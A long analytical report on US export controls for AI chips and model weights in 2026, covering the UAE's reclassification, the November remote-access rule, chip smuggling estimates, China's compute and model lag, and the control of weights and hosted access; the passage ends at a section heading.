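In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of the country groups for missile and chemical-weapons concerns and into A:5, the group for America's closest trade partners. It cited the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, a recent American military operation, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The change also lifted restrictions on American support for Emirati drone programmes, the kind of help Washington had refused for years.

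For AI chips, BIS approved named buyers and left everyone else under the old requirement. The notice, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lists three kinds of buyer that need no licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
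- eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI

G42 and Core42 have to become American companies by the April deadline or apply again. Other firms can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

The UAE has been a US "Major Defense Partner" since September 2024, but it is not a treaty ally and the title carries no defence guarantee. Its army can now import advanced chips without a licence, on better terms than any company in Thailand, which is a treaty ally. BIS kept some leverage by putting an expiry date on its approval for the two most important Emirati firms, but the chips they buy before then will stay in Abu Dhabi whatever happens to the approval.

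### The rule in force since November 2026

Days before BIS released its next rule, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US authorities suspect of smuggling chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The Republicans had just lost heavily in the midterm elections, which strengthened critics of China in Congress.

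BIS's announcement on 16 November described the rule, which took effect on 19 November, as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale took the wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all.

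The licence requirement for data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese and other restricted companies applies anywhere in the world if the supplier knows how the data centre will use the chips. The threshold is less than half the Diffusion Rule's annual allowance for a single small buyer. BIS adds up data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting customers among several sites.

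The control also covers computing power provided indirectly. If a data centre rents chips to a Japanese firm that is training a model for a Chinese one, it counts as providing computing power for the Chinese firm. Data centres have to know who owns or controls their customers and share enough of that information with their chip suppliers. If they don't, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The control also applies to American companies' overseas data centres. The one exemption is for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as a shop's suggestions, and it excludes anything that generates text, images or software.

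A data centre that was already providing "significant" computing power to such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. BIS reviews applications case by case. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that if a licence is delayed or refused, a data centre could lose its main tenant and the chips that secure its loans could lose value.

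Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, including data centres, whoever their customers are. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that these countries posed a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. It reviews applications case by case, weighing American security interests, the strength of the country's export controls and its co-operation on enforcement.

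Buyers based in the United States or with an American ultimate parent need no licence as long as their suppliers file monthly reports listing the chips, their total processing performance and who received them. Microsoft can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian telecoms company has to apply for one. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* reports that Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, said the rule would affect anyone there who wanted to own chips, including research institutes and national AI projects, while firms that rent from American cloud providers would notice it less.

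BIS can add more countries. It also said it might punish states that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them or lowering their status under the export regulations, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

Two of the five countries, Thailand and Brazil, are formal American allies. Thailand is a party to the 1954 Manila Pact, which remained in force after the alliance organisation built on it was dissolved. Brazil is a party to the 1947 Rio Treaty, a mutual defence treaty for the Americas. Both countries are also major non-NATO allies. Singapore lets American ships and aircraft use its bases but has no alliance treaty with the United States, and Malaysia and Indonesia have stayed out of alliances with Washington.

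The table compares the terms for a locally owned company, drawing on the review policies in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026):

| Country | Formal tie to the United States | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Mutual defence treaty | No licence |
| Israel | Major non-NATO ally, no defence treaty | No licence |
| Thailand, Brazil | Collective defence treaty, major non-NATO ally | Licence, decided case by case |
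| Singapore | Defence co-operation, no alliance | Licence, decided case by case |
| Malaysia, Indonesia | No alliance | Licence, decided case by case |
| UAE | Major Defense Partner, no treaty | Approved buyers exempt, others presumed approved |
| Saudi Arabia | Major non-NATO ally, no defence treaty | Licence, presumed approved |
| China | Rival | Presumed denied, but case by case for chips like the H200 |

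On paper, a Thai company asking for H200s faces the same standard of review as a Chinese company and a stricter one than a Saudi company. The Thai company can also apply for the newest chips, which BIS would normally refuse to a Chinese one. But Thailand is the only one of the three countries that the United States is bound by treaty to help defend, so the ranking makes sense only as a judgement about which countries chips leak from.

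Singapore partly disputes that judgement. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, that the government tracks those that do, and that American officials may come and check. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's reported chip revenue but used only about 1 per cent of the chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. These figures support Wong's claim that most of the chips never enter Singapore, but also explain why Washington worries about chips that firms there buy and ship elsewhere.

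**Israeli chip designers.** Israeli companies can still buy chips without a licence, but some now face trouble getting their own designs made. Since January 2025, BIS has told factories that make or package advanced logic chips to presume that these are restricted data-centre chips unless someone shows otherwise. One way to do this is for the designer to be "approved", by applying to BIS, or "authorised", which depends largely on where its headquarters are. The November rule narrowed the alternatives and required a licence for restricted chips from designers with neither status, even when the chips are going to a friendly country.

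According to Holland & Knight, only designers from Taiwan or from countries in group A:1 or A:5 can be authorised. Israel is in neither group, so if BIS has not already approved an Israeli designer, the designer's manufacturer could need a licence to send back the finished chips. A designer based in the UAE, which joined A:5 in July, appears to be eligible under the same wording.

The rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, about seven weeks after the deadline in BIS's regulatory plan. It removed the country tiers, the caps, the trusted status for data-centre companies and the control on model weights. BIS kept its claim over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are sent. It could hardly enforce the new controls on foreign data centres without that claim. NATO members such as Poland, which the Diffusion Rule would have capped, need no licence.

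### Can renting out computing power count as an export?

The November rule may go beyond what Congress has authorised. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of items within a foreign country, but a data centre can rent out its chips without shipping them. BIS first advised in 2009 that cloud services were therefore outside its powers, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

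On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would add remote access to what BIS may control. BIS lobbied for it, and in June the bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, proposed adding it to a larger bill, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

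BIS responds that it is regulating the hardware. An in-country transfer can be just a change of use. If a data centre that served only Malaysian firms starts providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese ones, BIS says, the chips have moved from a permitted use to a forbidden one. That is a transfer, and BIS has always been able to license transfers. In the rule, BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", as The Vanguard USA (2026) reported.

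This reasoning is strongest for new shipments. BIS has long refused licences because of a buyer's planned use of an item, and a supplier that knows a server will mostly be used by a Chinese company is in a similar position to one that knows a component will go into a missile. The reasoning is weaker for chips that a foreign company bought lawfully years ago and now rents to different customers. If renting to a new customer is a transfer of the chip, it is hard to see why BIS spent years telling cloud companies that their service was not an export. BIS's support for the bill also suggests that it doubted its own authority, though supporters could reply that the bill would only clarify an existing power.

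WilmerHale found a further gap in the 90-day deadline. The rule tells existing data centres to get a licence but does not specify which prohibition they would break without one. BIS also argued that some earlier arrangements were already illegal. Since 2023 its rules have restricted chips "for" Chinese companies, and BIS now reads this to include cases where a Chinese company paid for the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It urged companies with such arrangements to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* reported that renting computing power to Chinese firms had not been illegal before the rule.

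Courts may take a long time to settle any of this. The 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies normally sue over federal regulations, so a challenger would have to make the harder argument that BIS had exceeded its powers. Foreign data centres also have little reason to sue. Under the rule, operators without a licence may "face future export restrictions", and a company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips is unlikely to risk losing access to it by suing over the last one.

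### Lock in customers, or keep the chips in safe hands?

Supporters of wide sales argue that whoever supplies a country's first large data centres will probably supply the next ones. Engineers learn Nvidia's software, companies write their programs for it, and switching becomes expensive. On this view, customers refused American chips will buy from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, applied the argument even to China, repeatedly saying that selling more chips there would benefit the United States.

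Supporters of caps point out that buyers can use the chips to train frontier models or for military work, and that a chip keeps running after its owner changes sides or rents it to Chinese customers. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reported an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If that is roughly right, generous sales to third countries have undone a good part of the effect of refusing to sell to China.

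The effect of a US cap depends heavily on how many chips China could sell to the customers Washington turns away, which is the outsider's share, s, in the suppliers' game. The drone case shows what happens when that share is large. For AI chips it is probably still small. The rental figures support this, since Chinese companies would have less need to rent American chips in Malaysia if Huawei could meet demand at home, and a supplier that cannot fill domestic orders has few chips to export. Washington has also tried to lower the share by law, warning companies in May 2025 about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips. While the share stays small, the United States loses some revenue and goodwill under a cap but few permanent customers. It would lose more customers if Chinese production grew quickly, though countries that had already built their data centres around Nvidia would be slower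 to leave.

Lock-in also gives a supplier less control than it seems to, because the supplier can threaten a dependent buyer's future growth but cannot take back chips it has already sold. The Diffusion Rule addressed this by limiting how much any one country could hold. The November rule has no country caps and relies instead on licences and customer checks, which work only if officials and suppliers can find out who is using the chips.

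The Diffusion Rule was politically weak because it gave nineteen NATO allies the same chip ration as countries with no ties to Washington. The November rule offends fewer governments but treats ownership as a sign of trust, so American cloud companies can expand in Southeast Asia while local rivals wait for licences. This suits both sides of the argument in Washington, since customers still use American technology and American firms keep the chips. It is less attractive to Malaysia and Thailand, whose governments have to ask Washington if they want computing power of their own. *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, by Okun and Viterale, reports that Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, summed up the message to the region as "you can't have Chinese customers, period".

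## Do the chip controls hold back their targets?

The American controls have probably held back China's computing power a good deal and its AI models much less. In late 2026, estimates of the American advantage in AI computing power ranged from about seven to sixteen times, yet most testers put the best Chinese models only three to nine months behind. These figures and counts of smuggled chips measure different things, though people often quote them as if they measured one. A chip can reach China and sit in a warehouse, and a Chinese company can train a model in Malaysia without importing any chips.

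### Restricted chips that reached China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling. Its central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

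Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted this total down for allegations that might be false and up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of grey-market dealers in China by their typical sales and got 700,000.

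Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that is ever discovered. Epoch AI assumed about 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80, relying partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The known cases are also few. Two of them account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total:

- **Supermicro.** US prosecutors say that employees of this American server maker diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it to China.
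- **Megaspeed.** The Singapore company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, has a larger estimate. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the weaker models that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. The figure comes from the firm's own model of chip production and shipments, which outsiders cannot check.

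In December SemiAnalysis published some supporting evidence from customs records. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears in China's figures as Taiwanese and in Taiwan's as a sale to Malaysia. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. The customs category includes ordinary servers, but the ones that came through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price that only AI servers reach.

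SemiAnalysis puts this visible trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. The firm thinks even more chips reach China by re-export from the United States.

The 1.5 gigawatts is harder to convert into a number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* divided it by the power rating of a single chip and got 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million of the newer B200s. Epoch AI's conversions imply that a B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the range would be 2.1 to 3.8 million H100-equivalents, at least three times Epoch AI's central estimate. Chips smuggled during 2026 explain part of the difference. If SemiAnalysis counted the power for whole data centres, including cooling, that would explain another part.

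Smugglers also use allied countries for cover. In a Taiwanese case that Tom's Hardware describes, the suspects declared Japan as the destination for servers bound for China. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reports that CBS News and a non-profit found that a Chinese-owned "preferred partner" of Nvidia had agreed to lease 300 servers to what CBS called a small whisky importer in Taiwan.

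### Computing power Chinese firms can use

Chinese companies get computing power from smuggled chips, legally imported chips, chips made in China and chips rented abroad. The Institute for Progress put the total for 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Before the November rule, the think tank expected 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 per cent of it from American-designed chips.

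Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the institute estimates 24 per cent of China's computing power was rented and 22 per cent was smuggled. If those shares apply to the 4.6 million H100-equivalents, each source supplied about a million. By these estimates, nearly half of the total came through channels that the controls missed or failed to police.

Estimates of the rented share vary widely. The newsletter ChinaTalk put it at more than a third in April 2026. In November, its *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* gave two-fifths, while a new model in its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gave about a fifth. In the new model, rented chips make up a larger share, about a third, of the computing power that could train the most advanced AI systems. This is because such training needs large clusters, and rented chips tend to sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

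**Legal imports** have been small since 2025. Chinese customers had bought almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the rules, before Washington restricted it in April 2025. Washington has since approved shipments of nearly 900,000 AI chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. But Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to make companies buy domestic chips, and many H200s are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

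ByteDance and Alibaba still want the H200. ChinaTalk reports that they applied for 1.12 million of the chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Low H200 sales are therefore a poor measure of Chinese demand.

**Chinese chips** cannot yet make up for the American chips that the controls block. Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to provide less than 4 per cent of the computing power of those Nvidia ships worldwide. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated similar shares of 5 per cent in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, even after assuming that Huawei would make far more chips than public estimates suggested. The Institute for Progress, as quoted by the Hudson Institute, estimated Huawei's 2026 output at 1 to 2 per cent of American output.

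The shares fall because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's and Huawei cannot make enough to compensate. Memory is the main bottleneck, according to Epoch AI. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun producing a type of memory that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of what it makes of this type is usable. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study Huawei's flagship AI data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They put its computing power at about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

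Estimates of the overall American advantage depend on what they count. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at roughly sixteenfold, and Dan Wang's Freedom Frequency essay *America and China* puts it at about sevenfold. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which compares the chips installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, projects a gap of six to seven times in 2027 unless enforcement tightens.

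The November rule should widen the gap, though by how much depends on enforcement. ChinaTalk modeled how much later Chinese firms would reach a given amount of frontier computing power because of the rule. It estimated that by the end of 2028, every 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops would delay them by slightly over a month, so stopping half would delay them by five or six months.

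The exemption for systems that only recommend content could reduce that effect. The operator of the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from one company, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. ByteDance owns TikTok and could say that it uses much of its computing to recommend videos. A week after BIS announced the rule, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang under pressure from President Trump, which ChinaTalk saw as a sign that enforcement might be weak.

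### How far Chinese models lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in days. He took each major open-weight model's score on a common index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

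The same method gives 64 days for 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights. The December figure is higher only because 29 more days had passed. A lag measured this way grows daily until a new Chinese model appears, so estimates made at different points in the release cycle will differ. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer if American companies hold their models back longer than Chinese companies do.

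Most other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The same article cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and says the gap could grow to nine months. 80,000 Hours estimates six and a half months from dozens of tests, and Wang estimates six to nine.

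The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one fixed set of tests for models of all ages, because each test suits models from a particular period. Once the best models can answer nearly all the questions, their scores bunch together and the gap seems to shrink. On newer tests, the gap may seem to grow. Artificial Analysis, which revised its Intelligence Index in late 2026, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47. That 18-point gap is large, but it does not convert directly into months of lag.

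### Why a lag does not show what the controls caused

Nobody can measure exactly how much the controls slowed China, because nobody can observe how far behind it would have been without them. Companies fall behind for many reasons besides export controls. In Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi, although Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, so they would probably have less computing power even in an open market.

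The controls can also have a large effect that doesn't show in the lag between Chinese and American models, because Chinese developers learn from American models after their release, partly through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American labs closely.

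A rough calculation shows how long a lag a shortage of chips could produce by itself. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that developers get from a given amount of computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that it improves about sixfold a year. Suppose a Chinese lab has a tenth of its American rival's computing power. It can match what the rival does today once algorithms have become ten times as efficient, which takes

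12 × ln 10 ÷ ln 6 = 12 × 2.303 ÷ 1.792 ≈ 15 months.

The result changes with the inputs:

| Computing handicap | Yearly gain in efficiency | Equivalent lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 6 times | 13 months |
| 10 times | 6 times | 15 months |
| 16 times | 6 times | 19 months |
| 10 times | 3 times | 25 months |

The calculation assumes that capability depends only on computing power multiplied by efficiency, that both labs get each improvement at the same time, and that neither lab's chip supply grows. If both supplies doubled every year, computing power multiplied by efficiency would grow twelvefold a year, and the tenfold handicap would put the Chinese lab 11 months behind instead of 15. The lag would be longer if the Chinese lab learned of improvements late.

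Applied in reverse, the formula implies that an observed lag of six and a half months corresponds to a handicap of only about 2.6 times, far less than the national gap in computing power. Distillation and other ways of following American labs probably explain some of the difference. National totals may also be a poor guide to how much computing power one lab can use for one model, since American computing power also serves many more users. ChinaTalk estimates that China would lag by 13 to 14 months if it could not follow American labs. That lag corresponds to a handicap of about 7.5 times, close to the lower estimates of the national gap. The agreement is encouraging but could be a coincidence.

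Researchers can estimate the effect on computing power more directly. The Institute for Progress modelled chips made in 2026 and found that with no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China. With unrestricted H200 sales, the advantage would shrink to 1.2 to 6.7 times. The second scenario assumes Beijing lets the chips in, which it has not been doing.

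### What the controls cost suppliers

The best evidence on American suppliers predates most of the chip rules. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American firms whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and their bank borrowing, profits and employment fell. They also dropped Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the study found no evidence that they moved the business home or to friendly countries. The study covers controls on Chinese firms in many industries, so the $130 billion does not measure the cost of the AI chip rules.

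For chips, the clearest losses came when Washington changed course suddenly. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 for H20 stock and purchase commitments after the April restriction. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that since the November 2026 rule took effect, SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. Some of that business may come back if BIS grants licences, and some operators may find other tenants.

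Nvidia may lose little, because American demand for its chips remains strong and, when memory is scarce, making an H200 for China can mean making fewer of its newest chips for other customers. Data-centre owners in Southeast Asia are more exposed. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four countries there, that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused related loans. Much of the cost of restraining China has therefore fallen on companies in friendly states.

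### Time bought, or a rival sped up?

Supporters of the controls can point to quick results. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the new restrictions could push Zhipu's planned release of GLM-5.5 from November 2026 into 2027, and that Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million data-centre lease in Indonesia. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. The companies had relied on Nvidia's chips for their flagship models despite years of government pressure to buy Chinese chips.

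Critics reply that this reliance was useful to the United States. Patel and colleagues argue that when Chinese labs rent chips abroad, American companies earn the profits, the US government can monitor the work and cut off access almost instantly, and the labs have less reason to use Chinese chips. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, similarly calls offshore access a deliberate trade-off that drew Chinese business away from China's own chipmakers. Since the rule, Alibaba has said it will increasingly train its Qwen models on its own chips.

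The argument that controls strengthen Huawei by sending it customers is stronger for the long run than for the next year or two. New customers do little for a chipmaker that already sells all it can produce, and China's output depends on manufacturing equipment and memory, which the United States and its allies also restrict. Extra revenue and engineering experience could still help Huawei overcome these limits later. But Beijing was subsidising a domestic chip industry well before 2022, and its obstruction of H200 imports suggests that it would keep doing so even if Washington allowed unrestricted sales.

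Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 show what is at stake. They give the number of times by which installed American computing power would exceed what Chinese firms could use:

| | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict American enforcement** | 17 | 5 |
| **Looser, deal-making approach** | 5 | 3 |

Strict enforcement gives the larger gap in both columns. But if strictness caused China's output to grow fast, the choice would be between the upper right and lower left cells, and both are 5. Under strict enforcement, the United States would then have a larger lead in the meantime (about twelvefold in 2027, rather than sevenfold) but end the decade no further ahead and face a stronger competitor in the chip market.

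Several findings would help to show which of the two readings is right. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, and if it performs close to the best American models, that would show that Chinese hardware can be used to train such models. Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's matters more, because one successful model does not prove that there are enough chips for everyone. If that share falls to about 2 per cent in 2027, as the Council on Foreign Relations projected, the controls will have slowed China without yet creating a serious rival to Nvidia. A rising share would support the critics, especially if the growth came from Chinese customers who had previously rented Nvidia chips.

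The November rule's effects can also be measured by comparing Chinese labs, because it affected some more than others. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, while Moonshot, Zhipu and other small labs have smaller reserves. American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time, which affects both groups. If the small labs fall further behind the large ones during 2027, lost computing power is a likely cause, although the small labs are also short of money. If progress slows equally in both groups, the distillation crackdown is a better explanation.

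## Can model weights and model access be controlled the way chips are?

Chip controls seem to have held back China's computing power more than its models, partly because AI capability also spreads through files of model weights and answers sent over the internet. Officials have far less experience restricting these, and their methods for controlling chips depend on physical properties that files and online services lack.

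### How the three forms of transfer differ

| | Chips | Model weights | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can anyone count it?** | Yes, by unit and by TPP | Not once a copy is out | The developer can count accounts and requests |
| **Can the buyer copy it?** | No | Yes, perfectly | Not the model, but its answers can train an imitation |
| **Can the supplier recall it?** | No | No | It can stop serving, but past answers stay with the customer |
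| **Can the supplier switch it off?** | Not normally | No, unless the weights run only in sealed hardware | Yes, within hours |
| **Can officials trace it?** | Partly | Hardly | Yes, though users can hide behind resellers |
| **Can someone steal it?** | Yes, but in bulky shipments | Yes, and the owner may not notice | Thieves can steal accounts, not the model |
| **Does a sale use it up?** | Yes | No | Only while the customer is using it |

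Take a model with two trillion parameters, the size at which China has proposed to require export licences. At one byte per parameter it fills two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a copy takes

2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^9 bits a second = 16,000 seconds,

or about four and a half hours. The 750 H100s that would bring a data centre up to the limit in the November 2026 rule fill 94 servers and weigh some 12 tonnes.

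Someone can steal model weights by copying them, leaving the original in place. BIS tried to prevent such theft in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set security standards for trusted data-centre companies. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, these companies had to keep the most advanced closed weights on dedicated devices and cap the rate at which data could leave through each connection. A connection fast enough to extract the whole model in six months could offer only a narrow service, such as answering users' requests.

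Copying out a two-terabyte model over six months takes an average of roughly 127,000 bytes a second, equivalent to some 20,000 English words. A popular chatbot sends its users far more than that in total, so a cap on volume cannot protect the weights behind a large service. The protection has to come from an interface that returns only answers, not the weights.

Chips are easier to trace than model weights. The Diffusion Rule called for some companies to explain how they would show that chips had stayed in the approved country, and suggested measuring how quickly the chips responded to nearby secure servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 500 kilometres and cannot be in China. The method works only if the server can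 verify the chip's identity, and no similar method exists for locating a file on a machine that is not connected to the internet.

Quotas also make sense only for goods that buyers can't copy. A country with 10,000 chips can do less than one with 100,000, but a single copy of a model's weights gives the buyer the whole model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gives its weights to ten allies, and that each has an independent 3 per cent chance a year of losing a copy to a rival. The chance that the rival gets the model within three years is 1 − 0.97^30, or about 60 per cent. If the allies had bought chips instead, a rival that stole from one of them would get only that ally's chips.

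### The American control on closed weights

BIS put model weights on the Commerce Control List once, when it created entry 4E091 in the Diffusion Rule. The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS considered the amount of computing used in training a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

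An H100 can in theory perform 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If training achieves 40 per cent of that speed, 50,000 H100s would reach the threshold in

10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 5 million seconds,

or about 58 days. That is roughly the number of chips that the same rule would have let a middle-tier country import over three years.

Exporting such weights required a licence for every destination, but an exception covered companies based in the United States and the 18 exempt countries. Those companies could even keep the weights in other countries, apart from Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, if the site met the security standards. BIS would presume denial for companies based anywhere else. A Polish company could therefore have expected approval for chips, up to Poland's cap, but a refusal for a frontier model's weights. It could still have used the same model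 online, because the conditions for trusted companies did not prohibit them from selling access to AI models. These differences roughly match how much control a supplier keeps over chips, weights and hosted access.

The entry also covered models that Americans had not made. An Emirati company that trained a closed model of that size at home on controlled American chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to a Saudi company, though the exception for companies based in the exempt countries would still have applied.

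BIS made a large concession to open-weight models by exempting any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most capable published one. If a laboratory had published a leading model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the entry would no longer have covered closed models below that figure. BIS had little reason to withhold from Poland a model weaker than one Poland could download, but the exemption meant that a Chinese developer could raise the American threshold by publishing a better model.

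According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the entry covered models built on open-weight ones only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher.

A fixed threshold for training operations also goes out of date. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take only about 4 × 10^24 by November 2026, far below the threshold. The 2025 rule would have stopped exports of an older model while allowing exports of an equally capable newer one.

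Since the November 2026 rule removed entry 4E091, which BIS never enforced, no entry on the control list has named model weights. The weights of a closed American model probably have much the same status as ordinary commercial software, which seldom needs an export licence except for embargoed countries and certain users and uses.

BIS can still require a licence for a particular transfer by writing to the company. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter covering two models and access to them from abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the weights of such models stay in the United States while customers everywhere use their capabilities, so officials and companies are unsure what counts as an export. BIS has therefore stopped hosted access, a form of transfer it left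 unrestricted in 2025.

### Why published weights escape

American export rules exclude most published software and technology because officials cannot keep foreigners from seeing what anyone can read, and because requiring a licence to publish looks like unconstitutional censorship. The Diffusion Rule followed the same principle, and its security standards ended by stating that they did not apply to the "intentional publication" of weights, data or code.

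Just Security, an online law journal, has published an argument against changing this, on the grounds that developers of open models would have to check who their customers were, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. That objection is strong against a control on downloading but weaker against a rule that would delay or forbid publication of a few very dangerous models. Such a rule would make the constitutional question unavoidable.

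### The encryption precedent

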